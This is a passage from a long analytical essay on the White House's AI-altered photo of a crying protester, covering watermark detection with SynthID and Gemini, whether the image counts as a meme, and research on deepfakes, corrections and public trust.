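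The Intercept could not determine which test was wrong. Google's staff failed to reproduce the first result, which makes a false alarm somewhat more likely, but the company had an obvious interest in that answer and never explained the discrepancy. The tests neither establish nor rule out that the editor used Google's AI.

### The fault that Lead Stories found in July

Six months later, fact-checkers at Lead Stories also got contradictory answers from Gemini, which reported a SynthID watermark in a video but reported none in the same file in later chats. Maarten Schenk, the site's co-founder, found a cause and explains it in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*.

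Schenk made a picture and a video of a confused robot with Gemini, and shot a real photo and a real clip of a confused fact-checker. He opened four chats, uploaded a different file to each and asked whether it had a SynthID watermark. In each chat he then uploaded a second file of the opposite kind and asked again. Every time, Gemini repeated its conclusion about the first file, reporting a watermark in a real photo uploaded after a synthetic one and no watermark in a synthetic photo uploaded after a real one. Colleagues saw the same pattern with other files.

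Each time, Gemini briefly displayed a notice that it was connecting to a detection tool, so Schenk suspected that the chatbot was mixing up the results returned by the decoder. He advised people to start a new chat for every file. On 16 July Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this.

Nobody has shown that the July fault existed in January, and it doesn't fit The Intercept's results well. In the first test, the three files got different answers within one chat, but the fault should have given Noem's photo the same verdict as the file before it. If the journalists ran the later tests in that same chat, the fault should have repeated the original finding of Google AI, but those tests gave the opposite result. If they opened new chats, there was no earlier result to repeat unless they uploaded some other file first. The Intercept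 doesn't specify which they did.

Both episodes point to the same weakness. People asked a chatbot for a decoder's result and could not see what the decoder itself had returned.

### How much a negative result is worth

Suppose the chatbot passes on every result correctly. A finding of "no watermark" still tells a fact-checker much less than it seems to. An example with invented numbers shows why. Assume that half of the suspect images a fact-checker receives are altered, and that 40% of the altered ones come from tools that add a watermark the detector can read. Assume too that the detector catches 95% of watermarks and wrongly flags 1% of images without one. For 1,000 suspect images, that gives:

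| Images | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, with a watermark | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Altered, without a watermark | 300 | 3 | 297 |
| Unaltered | 500 | 5 | 495 |

Of the 802 images the detector leaves unflagged, 307 are altered, so a negative result lowers the chance that an image is altered from 50% to about 38%. A positive result is far more informative. It raises the chance to about 97%, since 193 of the 198 flagged images are altered.

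Even a detector with no misses or false alarms would barely help, because it would still not flag the 300 altered images without a watermark. The chance that an image with a negative result was altered would be 300/800, or 37.5%. Wider adoption of watermarks would help much more. If 90% of altered images carried a readable watermark, a negative result from the original, imperfect detector would lower the chance to about 13%.

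People could tell that the White House's picture was altered without using a detector, so the open question was which tool the editor had used. A negative result can be strong evidence on that question. Only 10 of the 307 altered images that the detector leaves unflagged have a watermark, so the chance that a watermarking tool made any one of them falls from 40% to about 3%. By that calculation, Gemini's third answer would strongly suggest that the editor did not use Google's tools. But the calculation assumes a 95% detection rate, which may not hold for an edit confined to a face, and Gemini had given the opposite answer earlier the same day.

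### Detection since May 2026

In January a SynthID check could not have detected an edit made with ChatGPT, because OpenAI's images did not yet carry the watermark. OpenAI announced on 19 May 2026 that it was adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company already attached Content Credentials to its images, but that screenshots and uploads can strip this metadata, while a watermark in the pixels is more likely to survive.

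OpenAI also opened a public web page, separate from its chatbot, that checks images for both SynthID and Content Credentials. If it finds neither, it gives no firm conclusion about whether OpenAI's tools made the image, which is more careful than Google's wording. Gemini recognises only the SynthID marks that Google's tools add, and OpenAI designed its checker for files from its own products, so a fact-checker has to try both. Neither will flag a picture from a tool that adds no watermark.

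The new arrangement got a public test in July. Mitch McConnell, the senior senator from Kentucky, had gone into hospital on 14 June and had hardly appeared in public since. A picture then spread on Reddit and X that seemed to show him in a hospital bed, in distress and covered in tubes. On 8 July the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*. The mark had survived as people took screenshots and passed them from one platform to another, as The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reported. (It probably wasn't the first. The Intercept had already credited SynthID in January with exposing a fake arrest photo of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president.)

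Lead Stories ran a picture purporting to show Mitch McConnell on life support through OpenAI's checker, which identified it as made with OpenAI's tools (Payne, 2026, *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*). Payne also lists visible flaws. The tubes run into each other without connecting to anything, the skin looks like wax, and the monitors behind the bed are warped. Payne searched for news reports that McConnell was on life support and found none from credible outlets.

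Unlike in the Levy Armstrong case, there was no original photograph to compare, so fact-checkers could not use the kind of overlay that had settled the question in January. But the AI tool had apparently produced the whole picture, and its maker had adopted the watermark seven weeks earlier. If the hoaxer had used a generator without a watermark, fact-checkers would have had to rely on the picture's flaws and the lack of news reports. Such flaws are likely to become rarer as image generators improve.

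Four days after Snopes published its finding, a new photo showed McConnell in a rehabilitation facility with his wife, Elaine Chao. Users on X claimed that this one was AI-generated too, or that it dated from a hospital stay in 2023. A watermark check could not have shown that the photo was real, because an unmarked fake gives the same negative result as a real photograph. McCullough (2026) reported in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* that the fact-checking site PolitiFact searched for earlier copies online and found none, and that several digital forensics experts who analysed the picture found no evidence of AI generation. Snopes' staff now use SynthID in practically all their stories about fake images, but in *Fauci rumors, spotting AI images and more* they advise readers not to use it as their only source.

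## Whether the altered photo was a meme

### The case for the White House

No official has argued at length that the altered photo was a meme. Dorr asserted it, Jackson mocked people who asked, and the spokesperson who wrote to NOTUS added only that memes help get the message across. Judging the defence fairly requires piecing it together from what these officials and their sympathisers have told interviewers about the account in general.

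The first argument is that everyone knows what kind of account this is. Dorr described its approach in *Memer-in-Chief* (Devlin, 2025), an interview that the conservative site The Daily Signal published five days after the White House posted the cartoon of the weeping woman. He gave Trump the nickname in the title and said the team's ethos was to communicate quickly and irreverently. He said the posts were "arming people with the tools to go start conversations in their communities". By January 2026 the account's followers had seen months of crowns, capes and cartoons, and on this view they had no more reason to expect a documentary record from it than from a late-night comedy show.

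Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who founded the influencer marketing firm Total Virality, told Huamani that people who are "terminally online" would see the picture and "instantly recognize it as a meme". *Republicans and Democrats process the implied meanings of Trump and Harris differently* (Dolan, 2026) gives some experimental support to the idea that insiders read politicians differently. It found that listeners more often caught what a politician implied when they belonged to the same party. But the study tested sentences, which give listeners words to interpret, whereas tears in a photograph look like a plain fact.

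The best point in the White House's favour is that the original photo was already public. Noem had posted it half an hour earlier, and Leavitt shared it too. Someone who wants a forgery to pass as genuine doesn't usually leave the real picture on a cabinet secretary's account. The White House version also had text across it calling Levy Armstrong a "far-left agitator", which is one of the oldest meme formats and would keep anyone from mistaking it for a news agency's picture.

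Few people outside the administration have defended the photo itself. Henry generally praised the social media team's work. When the cartoon caused a row in 2025, some commenters argued that the joke was justified because the woman had been arrested for trafficking fentanyl, according to The Daily Beast. That argument is about whether the target deserved ridicule, so it wouldn't help justify a picture that shows something that didn't happen.

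### What the critics objected to

Rand, the Cornell information scientist, told Huamani that calling the picture a meme looked very much like an attempt to pass it off as a joke, presumably to shield the White House from criticism for posting manipulated media. He was right to hedge both remarks, since he was inferring a motive. His point that this picture's purpose was more ambiguous than the cartoons' is easier to check, because it depends on the pictures.

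Farid made a similar comparison with a video in which Trump, flying a fighter jet, dumps feces on protesters. He told the Daily Herald that the video was "tasteless and disturbing" but "not designed to be deceptive". He thought the altered photo fell "on the deceptive side" because it was manipulated and unlabelled, and could easily convince viewers that it was real. Don Moynihan, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, called the photo "a new level of manipulative propaganda" because it looked completely plausible and the change demeaned the person under arrest.

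The digital rights group EFF accused the White House of using technology to lie. It rejected the idea that the post was merely "owning the libs", internet slang for provoking liberals for fun.

A defender of political cartoons could accept much of this criticism. Michael Spikes, who researches news media literacy at Northwestern University, complained that an altered image "crystallizes an idea of what's happening, instead of showing what is actually happening". But every editorial cartoon does that, and people rarely call cartoonists liars. The complaint is convincing only if viewers think the image shows what actually happened, so it matters how a joke picture differs from one that is simply false.

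### When a false picture is a joke

An altered photo seems to count as a meme only if viewers can tell that it is false and the falsity makes the point. The philosopher Noël Carroll (2018), in *When is someone “just joking”?*, divides a joke roughly into a set-up and a punchline. Prakken (2025), in *Humorous political rhetoric in the US*, draws on a related theory in which a joke brings together two clashing ideas that overlap just enough to make sense. His example is Joe Biden's line that he was a grown man running against a six-year-old. Listeners know that Trump isn't six, and the exaggeration conveys the criticism. Anyone who took the line literally would miss the joke and believe something false about Trump's age.

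The cartoon of the weeping woman meets both conditions. It is plainly a drawing, and any humour comes from the clash between a gentle style that people associate with children's films and the arrest of a drug trafficker. Many people found it cruel, but one can explain the joke by pointing to the part that is made up. Even someone who took the cartoon literally would have got the main facts of the arrest right.

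The altered photo fails the first condition for anyone who sees it on its own, because nothing in it shows that it was edited and people do cry when agents arrest them. The Associated Press treated the post as a factual claim. Its fact check in the San Mateo Daily Journal opens by saying that the administration "misrepresented" the arrest.

For the second condition, suppose that Levy Armstrong really had wept. The White House could then have posted a genuine image with the same caption, and it would have made the same point, that the agitator had been reduced to tears. So the tears being fake isn't what makes the post funny. The White House also altered the official portrait of Jimmy Gomez, a congressman, to show him sobbing, and that joke does depend on the tears being fake. If he really had sobbed while sitting for his portrait, the picture would be strange news rather than a taunt.

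The White House's defenders can reasonably reply that the joke lies in the pair of pictures. Someone who had just seen Noem's version might read the second one as "she wouldn't cry, so we made her". Levy Armstrong understood it similarly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump officials used AI to distort a photo of an anti-ICE activist* quotes her as saying, "They needed to manufacture an image of me broken." The photo could therefore meet both conditions for viewers who knew the two versions.

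But the White House didn't post the two photos side by side, which would have been easy and would have made the joke, cruel as it was, clear to everyone. A viewer who saw only the altered photo had no reason to look for another version on Noem's account. Even people who followed the story could confuse the two. The same Inquirer column, written in February by someone who knew the photo was fake, wrongly says the altered version also appeared on Noem's account.

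The caption doesn't mark the picture as a meme either. It names a real person, reports a real arrest and gives the government's view of the offence. A reader can dismiss "far-left agitator" as opinion and still believe Levy Armstrong was crying, because the phrase describes her politics and gives no hint that the photograph was altered.

The White House has made jokes about deportation without falsifying the record. In 2025 it set a deportation video to "Closing Time", a song about a bar turning out its last customers. Leavitt defended the choice by saying the song "sums up our immigration policy pretty well" (Allen and McCue, 2025, *White House Meme Machine and Strategy Behind It*). People can find that tasteless, but the joke comes entirely from the soundtrack. Her answer shows that the administration expected people to learn something about its policy from its jokes. McLaughlin, a White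 House meme-maker, wrote on leaving the job that the memes were "not entertainment for entertainment's sake", as The Daily Beast reported. If the posts are meant to inform, people can fairly ask whether what they show is true.

Some supporters laughed, but that doesn't settle whether the photo was a meme. A joke works when people see something as both wrong and OK, according to an explainer from the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), and that is easier when the victim is a stranger or an adversary. Levy Armstrong was both to a supporter of the immigration raids. Such a supporter could laugh just as hard while believing she had really cried, so laughter is no evidence that people knew the photo was altered.

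Levy Armstrong told the Inquirer's columnist that the darkened skin and exaggerated features reminded her of "Sambo" and "mammy" images, racist caricatures that white Americans used to ridicule Black people during slavery and segregation. Whoever made the edit may not have had that history in mind. But the caricatures were also meant to be funny, so her complaint would stand even if the altered photo were funny.

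Calling a picture satire doesn't make people recognise it as satire. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes an Instagram video of photorealistic but entirely synthetic interviews with Iranians after an imagined fall of their government. The video's description called it satire and included the hashtag "#ai", but the video lacked the AI label that Instagram required. The study still classed it as plausible disinformation or misleading information, even though its maker had disclosed more than the White House did.

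The rest of the defence depends on a loose sense of "meme", from which Dorr's reply shifts unnoticed to a narrower one. In the loose sense, a meme is almost any picture that spreads online, and the altered photo became one within hours. But a picture can spread widely and be completely misleading, so this sense doesn't answer the complaint. The narrower sense, a joke that its audience can recognise, would answer it, but the photo was a meme in that sense only for people who already knew the original.

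### Two audiences and a retreat

In the same remark about the terminally online, Henry told Huamani that grandparents might not understand the meme but would ask their children or grandchildren about it because it "looks real". He meant this as a reason why the post works, but it assumes that some viewers will take the tears as genuine, which is most of Farid's point. Henry was giving his own analysis, and there's no evidence that White House staff planned it that way. His account is also rather optimistic, since some grandparents won't ask and some grandchildren won't know the answer.

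People who know both versions of a picture like this can therefore enjoy the ridicule, while people who have seen only the altered one come away thinking that a protest leader broke down when agents arrested her. Both impressions are useful to an administration that wants to look strong on immigration. When somebody objects, officials can call the picture a meme, but the people who believed it was real may never hear them say so.

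Carroll calls "I was only joking" a "get out of jail free card" that is usually worth trying. But the speaker normally has to withdraw a claim to use it. A man who makes a crack about his wife's driving and then says he was joking has to stop claiming, at least officially, that she drives badly. Dorr withdrew nothing, because his reply never mentioned the tears, and someone who believed they were real could have read the whole reply and still believed it.

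The philosopher Zoe Walker argues in *Just kidding?* (2023) that claiming to have been joking gives a speaker an especially powerful kind of deniability. The claim can weaken the listener's evidence that the speaker was serious. It can also act directly on the listener's belief, partly because jokes have an aesthetic side. Walker calls this second effect "aesthetic gaslighting". Jackson's jumbled capitals seem like a crude attempt at it, since they made a sensible question look humourless.

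Walker's argument concerns whether speakers meant what they said. But even if everyone at the White House sincerely meant the post as a joke, the photograph would still leave a viewer with a false belief about what happened at the arrest. Learning that the staff were joking wouldn't correct that belief unless somebody also mentioned that the arrested woman hadn't cried.

The same retreat came in April 2026, over the picture of Trump as a Christ-like figure. Trump posted it without a caption on the evening of Orthodox Easter. It shows him in a white robe with light coming from his hands, one of which rests on the forehead of a man in a hospital bed. Prominent Christian commentators who usually support him objected, and he deleted it the next day. The February video of the Obamas had also been taken down. After Trump gave reporters his explanation about a doctor, Vance said on Fox News that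 the president "was posting a joke" and had removed it because many people "weren't understanding his humor", according to National Catholic Register's *Vance Says Trump Was ‘Posting a Joke’ With Now-Deleted Jesus-Like Image*.

These accounts conflict, because if Trump really took the figure for a Red Cross doctor, there was no joke to misunderstand. Vance seems to have come up with his explanation afterwards, which is a reason to be careful with similar explanations of other posts. But it doesn't prove that the January explanation was also an afterthought. Dorr called the picture a meme on the same day and had been using the word for such posts for almost a year.

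A joke can also lose its context when someone else reposts it. In 2024 Elon Musk, who owns X, reposted a fake campaign video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the original post labelled the video as parody but Musk's did not, though he defended the repost as parody. The altered arrest photo never had a label, so when Vance reposted it, his followers saw the same unexplained picture as everyone else.

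Outrage helps such posts spread. People who repost the picture to condemn it show it to others who don't follow the White House, some of whom reply or repost it themselves. Platforms tend to promote posts that draw replies and reposts. Henry thought a fierce reaction was all the better for this reason. Critics spread the picture by objecting to it, but if they stay quiet, it goes uncorrected. Their anger can also become the subject of the next joke, as it did in Jackson's post.

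Prakken describes trolling, which means provoking people to get an emotional reaction, as a way to persuade the troll's friends and onlookers. The troll doesn't expect to convert the angry liberal, but the liberal's anger reassures this audience that their side is right.

News coverage showed the original and altered photos side by side, so the outrage spread the correction along with the fake. This would undermine an attempt to make people believe the tears were real, but it would suit someone who wanted a fight. Dorr and Jackson behaved as if they welcomed the fight. However, they replied after the edit had been exposed, so their replies don't show what the staff hoped for at 10:54 that morning, when hardly anyone could have noticed the edit.

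### Research on misread satire

The best measurements of how often people believe satire come from *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* (Poulsen, Bond and Garrett, 2023). The polling firm YouGov surveyed a panel every two weeks for six months in 2019, each time asking respondents to rate ten false claims from political stories that had recently been popular on Facebook. The researchers analysed answers from 480 Democrats and Republicans about 120 falsehoods, 48 of them from satirical sites such as *The Onion* and *The Babylon Bee*.

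The researchers reduced each satirical story to a plain statement, so respondents saw no picture, source or joke. One *Babylon Bee* headline had Ilhan Omar, a Muslim congresswoman from Minnesota, asking why Israelis "insist on being Jews". The survey turned this into a claim that she had called being Jewish an inherently hostile act. She hadn't said this, but about 20% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats marked the claim "definitely true".

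On average, 7% of respondents marked a satirical claim "definitely true", compared with 9% for falsehoods from other sources. Some of them probably gave that answer to support their party rather than because they believed the claim. In a separate survey after the 2020 election, about 4% gave the same answer to falsehoods that researchers had invented and that nobody could have read before. Subtracting that figure leaves roughly 3% for satire and 5% for other falsehoods, but these are only rough estimates because the two surveys took place in different years.

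Satire does seem to be slightly harder to believe than ordinary misinformation. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true), satire's average rating was 2.35 and ordinary misinformation's was 2.41. Claims from stories with more likes, shares and comments on Facebook were easier to believe, and the link was stronger for satire. At around 50,000 such reactions, satire was no longer harder to believe than ordinary misinformation. Poulsen and colleagues couldn't tell whether popularity made people believe the claims or believable claims became popular.

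The satirical sites in the study present themselves as satire, yet a noticeable minority of people still believed some of their claims, perhaps after hearing them second-hand. This weakens the argument that an account's reputation protects its audience. The White House account belongs to a government and mixes jokes with real announcements. One would expect it to mislead more people, but the study can't confirm that. It covered text in 2019, didn't record who had seen which story, and included nothing like an altered photograph from an official source.

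*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) presents a web experiment in which people sort 20 images into real photographs and AI-generated ones. It reports that participants in recent studies with similar designs did only slightly better than guessing. Participants in such tests know that some of the pictures are fake, while people scrolling through X have had no warning. Most of the altered photo was also real, so viewers had less to notice. Both differences suggest that the tears would be hard to recognise as fake without the original, but this is an inference, because the tests used wholly generated pictures.

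### Research on joking politicians

Prakken, a doctoral researcher at the University of Groningen, studied how politicians use humour. He collected 498 tweets and three speeches from May 2019 by Trump and the progressive congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Several people coded each joke as aggressive, friendly, self-promoting or self-mocking, so that the results didn't depend on one person's judgment.

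Trump made about 1.2 humorous remarks a minute at his rallies but joked in only about 9% of his tweets, according to *Donald Trump weaponizes humor through “dark play” to test boundaries* (Dolan, 2026). Of those humorous tweets, 92% were aggressive, meaning that they ridiculed someone. That percentage is based on a small sample. The study covered 498 tweets, not all of them Trump's, so fewer than about 45 were humorous tweets by him. Ocasio-Cortez joked in about 29% of her tweets, also mostly at someone's expense, but hardly at all in her speech.

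Ocasio-Cortez and Jackson both used humour to deflect criticism. After critics attacked an exaggerated claim that Ocasio-Cortez had made about the economy, she called it "dry humor" and compared Republicans to Dwight Schrute, the humourless salesman in the television comedy *The Office*. The argument then shifted from whether she was right to whether her critics could take a joke. Jackson's reply in January did the same thing, so the tactic isn't limited to one party. But people could reread Ocasio-Cortez's sentence and judge whether she had exaggerated, whereas nobody could find the edit in the altered photo by looking at it more closely.

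Prakken thinks the tactic is close to risk-free. "You can hide behind a joke while still persuading people," he told an interviewer at the University of Groningen, citing research that people take jokes as seriously as other statements. He also describes "dark play", in which someone never reveals that they are joking and the joke slowly turns into a serious proposal. His example is Greenland, which Trump first joked about acquiring and then seriously pushed to acquire.

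That larger claim is much less certain than the counts. The study examined what two politicians said in one month and didn't measure the effect on listeners. It also predates easy AI editing, and none of its material was an altered photograph. Prakken warns liberals against denying that conservatives find such things funny, and that warning seems right here. Dorr may well have found the picture hilarious, but people who saw only his version would still have been wrong about how Levy Armstrong behaved.

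## What altered official images do to belief and trust

Michael Spikes, a media literacy researcher at Northwestern, told Huamani that the government "should be a place where you can trust the information" and that sharing altered pictures erodes that trust. Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor at UCLA, thought AI would worsen "an absence of trust" and leave people unsure what counts as evidence. Farid asked why anyone should believe a source that mixes real and fake.

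These remarks contain four claims that need different evidence. The first is that a false picture changes what people believe about the person in it. The second is that the impression lasts after a correction, which Spikes may have had in mind when he said that an altered image "crystallizes" an idea of events. The third, which Spikes and Farid both implied, is that fakes from an official source make people doubt its true statements. The fourth, suggested by Srinivasan's worry about evidence, is that people can more easily dismiss what is real when fakes are common.

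No published experiment seems to have used the altered photo, and most of the relevant ones used video or text. They give fairly good support to the claim about the person shown and mixed results on corrections. Hardly anyone has tested the claim about official sources. The claim about dismissing real evidence is much better supported for text than for video.

### Beliefs about the person shown

A convincing fake can do as much damage as a real video, according to *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026). In one of its three experiments, 275 Americans watched a one-minute video of a fictional local official, John Carter, who seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some saw an actor's real performance, others saw a deepfake with a different face swapped in, and a control group saw a version in which slot-machine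 noise drowned out the confession.

Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty). Those who saw the deepfake without any warning averaged 2.14, while the control group averaged −0.29. Those who saw the real performance averaged 2.18, so the face swap made almost no difference. Each of these groups had fewer than 50 people, but a gap of more than two points on a seven-point scale is hard to attribute to chance.

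The effect of fake tears is harder to predict. Carter's confession gave viewers reason to think he had committed a crime, whereas the altered photo only made it look as if Levy Armstrong had broken down, which could prompt either contempt or pity. The caption encouraged contempt, but nobody seems to have measured how people reacted.

Fakes can also hurt people the audience already knows. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues. They showed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake had Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat in Congress, sympathising with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. The Dutch one had Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian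 Democrat, attacking immigrants.

Participants found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, yet their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. The drop was largest among people who had liked the politician, since opponents already thought poorly of them. Participants' wider political views didn't change, and Americans who watched the Pelosi video were no more supportive of the riot. If the altered photo worked the same way, it would have lowered opinions of Levy Armstrong most among people who admired her, and it would not have changed anyone's mind about ICE.

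These experiments may understate the effect of a subtle edit like the tears, for two reasons. Hameleers and his colleagues chose statements so out of character that many viewers became suspicious, whereas crying during an arrest is ordinary behaviour. People are also worse at catching fake photographs than fake videos. In a large study described in the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026), AI programs spotted fake still photos of faces with up to 97% accuracy. Participants could not identify them, though they did better than the programs with video.

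Other results are less alarming. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade deepfakes of invented political scandals on 443 people. The videos planted false memories of the scandals and in some cases cut people's stated willingness to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than plain text. In *Deepfaking the Past* (Soto-Sanfiel and Fu, 2026), people's memory of a message, and their sense that it was true, faded faster when they had watched a deepfake of a dead historical figure deliver it than when they had read it. A review of the field by von Sikorski and Hameleers, *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the evidence on the impact of such material as mixed.

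A false picture can change what people believe about someone, but a false sentence may do so just as well. If the White House had only written that Levy Armstrong sobbed as agents led her away, many of its followers would probably have believed it. But a reader might have asked who saw it happen, whereas a photograph seems to show it directly.

### Whether the impression survives a correction

Clark and Lewandowsky gave some participants a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others a specific warning that the video they were about to watch was a deepfake. They then asked everyone to explain their answers. The table shows how many people in the experiment with 275 Americans thought Carter was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

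| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real performance | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Confession drowned out | 10.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

The specific warning lowered the average guilt rating for the deepfake from 2.14 to 0.62, closing a little over 60% of the gap between the unwarned viewers and the control group. But nearly half of the people who received the warning still relied on a confession they had just been told was fake.

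The other two experiments gave similar results. In the first, with 175 Americans, those who saw the deepfake after a specific warning rated Carter's guilt at 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group. The difference, almost one standard deviation (d = 0.96), is large for this kind of research. Some of them may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at the 52 who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. Of those, 28 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

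The third experiment used an AI-generated video of an invented vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. Among 223 British participants, 87.5% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning believed the confession because of the video, compared with 56% of those who were warned.

The study's set-up may have inflated these numbers. Carter is fictional, so he was neither guilty nor innocent outside the story, and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. Some may have answered as they would about a film character, whom people call guilty while knowing he is played by an actor. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Levy Armstrong, by contrast, is a real person with a public record, and anyone who wanted to check could watch video of her arrest.

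Both researchers worked on a larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), which consisted of two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Everyone read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run, in which a local politician, Christian Whittaker, called the road dangerous and said that the culprit would be caught and punished. Most then watched a deepfake in which a woman on a podcast claimed to have seen Whittaker driving the car. A control group read only the briefing, which gives a better baseline than a video with noise over it.

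People who had received a specific warning still thought Whittaker guiltier than the control group did, but less guilty than people without a warning did. In the second experiment, the researchers also told some participants that the witness was a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and this description cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with an unlabelled video in which the witness was a respected doctor.

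Spearing and colleagues explain this with a theory about how people remember events. Someone who hears that Whittaker caused the crash builds a story in which he was driving. A correction removes him and leaves a gap, because the car still had a driver. People find such gaps uncomfortable and tend to fill them with the discredited answer.

If that theory is right, the altered photo should be easier to correct than the deepfakes in these experiments. Learning that the tears are fake leaves no gap, because Noem's picture shows what Levy Armstrong's face looked like. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction, and it concerns only the factual belief that she cried.

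Feelings about her may be harder to correct. Hameleers and his colleagues showed some participants a point-by-point fact-check straight after the deepfake. Petrova reports that it made people even less likely to believe the video but did not repair the politician's reputation. The fact-check is closer to what happened in January than an advance warning would be, because X users attached their note only after many people had seen the post.

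Americans who watched the Pelosi deepfake twice thought slightly less of her than those who watched it once, although they didn't find it more believable. News organisations that exposed the White House's edit could hardly explain the story without showing the altered photo, so they generally printed it beside the original, and readers saw the tears again.

But the bad feeling towards Pelosi and Buma had largely faded by the end of the week in which the experiment ran. Corrections have worked better in other studies. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal badly hurt an innocent politician, but a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the harm and sometimes removed it. A 300-person follow-up to the homemade deepfake study found no lasting change in beliefs or memories once the researchers had explained the deception.

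Unlike fact-checkers, researchers who debrief participants can explain the fake to everyone who saw it. On this evidence, most people who read a clear correction of the altered photo probably stopped believing the tears were real. Some may have kept a slightly worse opinion of Levy Armstrong for a few days.

### Trust in the government's true statements

Farid's question is partly about what people ought to believe. It is reasonable to doubt an account's next photograph after learning that it posts altered ones. It would be more worrying if followers trusted the account exactly as before. The harm Spikes described comes when the doubt spreads to accurate government information, such as a hurricane warning or a correct account of an arrest.

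This would be fairly simple to test properly. Researchers could show people an altered picture from an official account, tell them it was altered, and then ask whether they believe a true statement from the same account. A comparison group would see only the statement. No published experiment seems to have done this, so the claim rests on studies of related questions and on polls.

Spearing and colleagues found a hint of such spillover. In their second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness before the podcast clip began. People warned about the deepfake rated the voiceover as less reliable than people who weren't warned, even though the warning concerned the video and the voiceover sounded like separate commentary from a journalist. Doubt about a fake can therefore spread to material presented with it. But the voiceover was part of the same clip, so this is only weak evidence that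 doubt would spread to a government's next announcement.

The same study varied the credibility of the woman in the video, and people believed her less when they thought she was a fraudster. This bears only loosely on Farid's question, because the woman was the person depicted, while the source at issue in January was the account that posted the picture. Spearing and colleagues leave the effect of discrediting a fake's creator to future research.

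In early February 2026, less than two weeks after the White House posted the altered photo, YouGov asked adult US citizens whether 40 actions by a president were acceptable. *Acceptability of Presidential Actions* (2026) reports that 74% called it unacceptable to post AI-altered content about real events, 10% called it acceptable and 16% weren't sure. None of the other 39 actions, which included defying the Supreme Court and withholding disaster aid for political reasons, had a higher share of "unacceptable" answers.

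The question didn't mention Levy Armstrong or name a president, and people may judge an abstract rule more severely than a post by a politician they like. An earlier poll suggests they do. In October 2025, YouGov (2025) showed 1,091 adults the AI-generated video of Trump dropping sewage on protesters from a fighter jet. Overall, 70% disapproved of Trump posting it, but Republicans were almost evenly split, with 43% against and 42% in favour, and the word they chose most often to describe it was "funny".

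People can disapprove of a post, however, without trusting the government any less. They may think it is beneath the presidency and still believe what the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes, or they may never have believed the White House in the first place.

Trust in official information has fallen. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults in July and August, reports that the share with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information fell between 2024 and 2026 from 26% to 18% for inflation, from 26% to 16% for health care, and from 22% to 13% for elections and politics. The margin of error is about four points, so the declines are real, but their exact size is uncertain.

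The declines in trust shouldn't be blamed on altered pictures. The administration's images have mostly been about immigration and the president's opponents, but trust in government information fell just as clearly on health care and jobs. Thomson-DeVeaux and Sanders (2026), in *Mistrust of US government information is rising across major issues*, suggest that Trump's attempts to dismantle parts of the federal bureaucracy may have affected confidence. A Maryland Democrat they interviewed complained about shifting health recommendations. Most people hadn't seen even the most notorious of the AI posts. When YouGov asked about the fighter jet video two to four days after Trump posted it, 36% had watched it, and only 22% of Americans followed him on any platform.

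Pronounced shifts along party lines drove the changes of the past two years, according to a press release from AP-NORC (2026). A Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican in 2026, so part of the change probably reflects who was in office rather than anything the government posted.

A comparison with 2019 is more informative because Trump was president then too. Thomson-DeVeaux and Sanders report that mistrust has grown at least slightly since then on nearly every subject in the survey. On education, for instance, the share with little or no trust rose from 37% to 53%. The spread of AI-generated posts is one difference between Trump's two terms, but there are many others, including the closure of entire agencies.

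Srinivasan also told Huamani that when the White House shares AI-generated content, it gives other people in power permission to share unlabelled synthetic material. This is plausible, but the altered photo can't have started the practice, because Newsom's press office had posted its uncaptioned picture of a swollen-faced Trump more than four months earlier. Newsom's staff may well have taken their cue from Trump's earlier posts, which would fit Srinivasan's idea. However, parody accounts and campaign pranks existed before either man's posts.

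### Dismissing real evidence

When fakes are common, a politician caught doing something embarrassing can call the evidence fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of doing so the "liar's dividend." *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults.

Participants read or watched a report of a real Democratic or Republican politician saying something insensitive or embarrassing. The researchers then showed some of them an invented rebuttal in which the politician falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. In one version, the politician suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more. In another, the politician blamed opponents to rally supporters. A comparison group saw no response.

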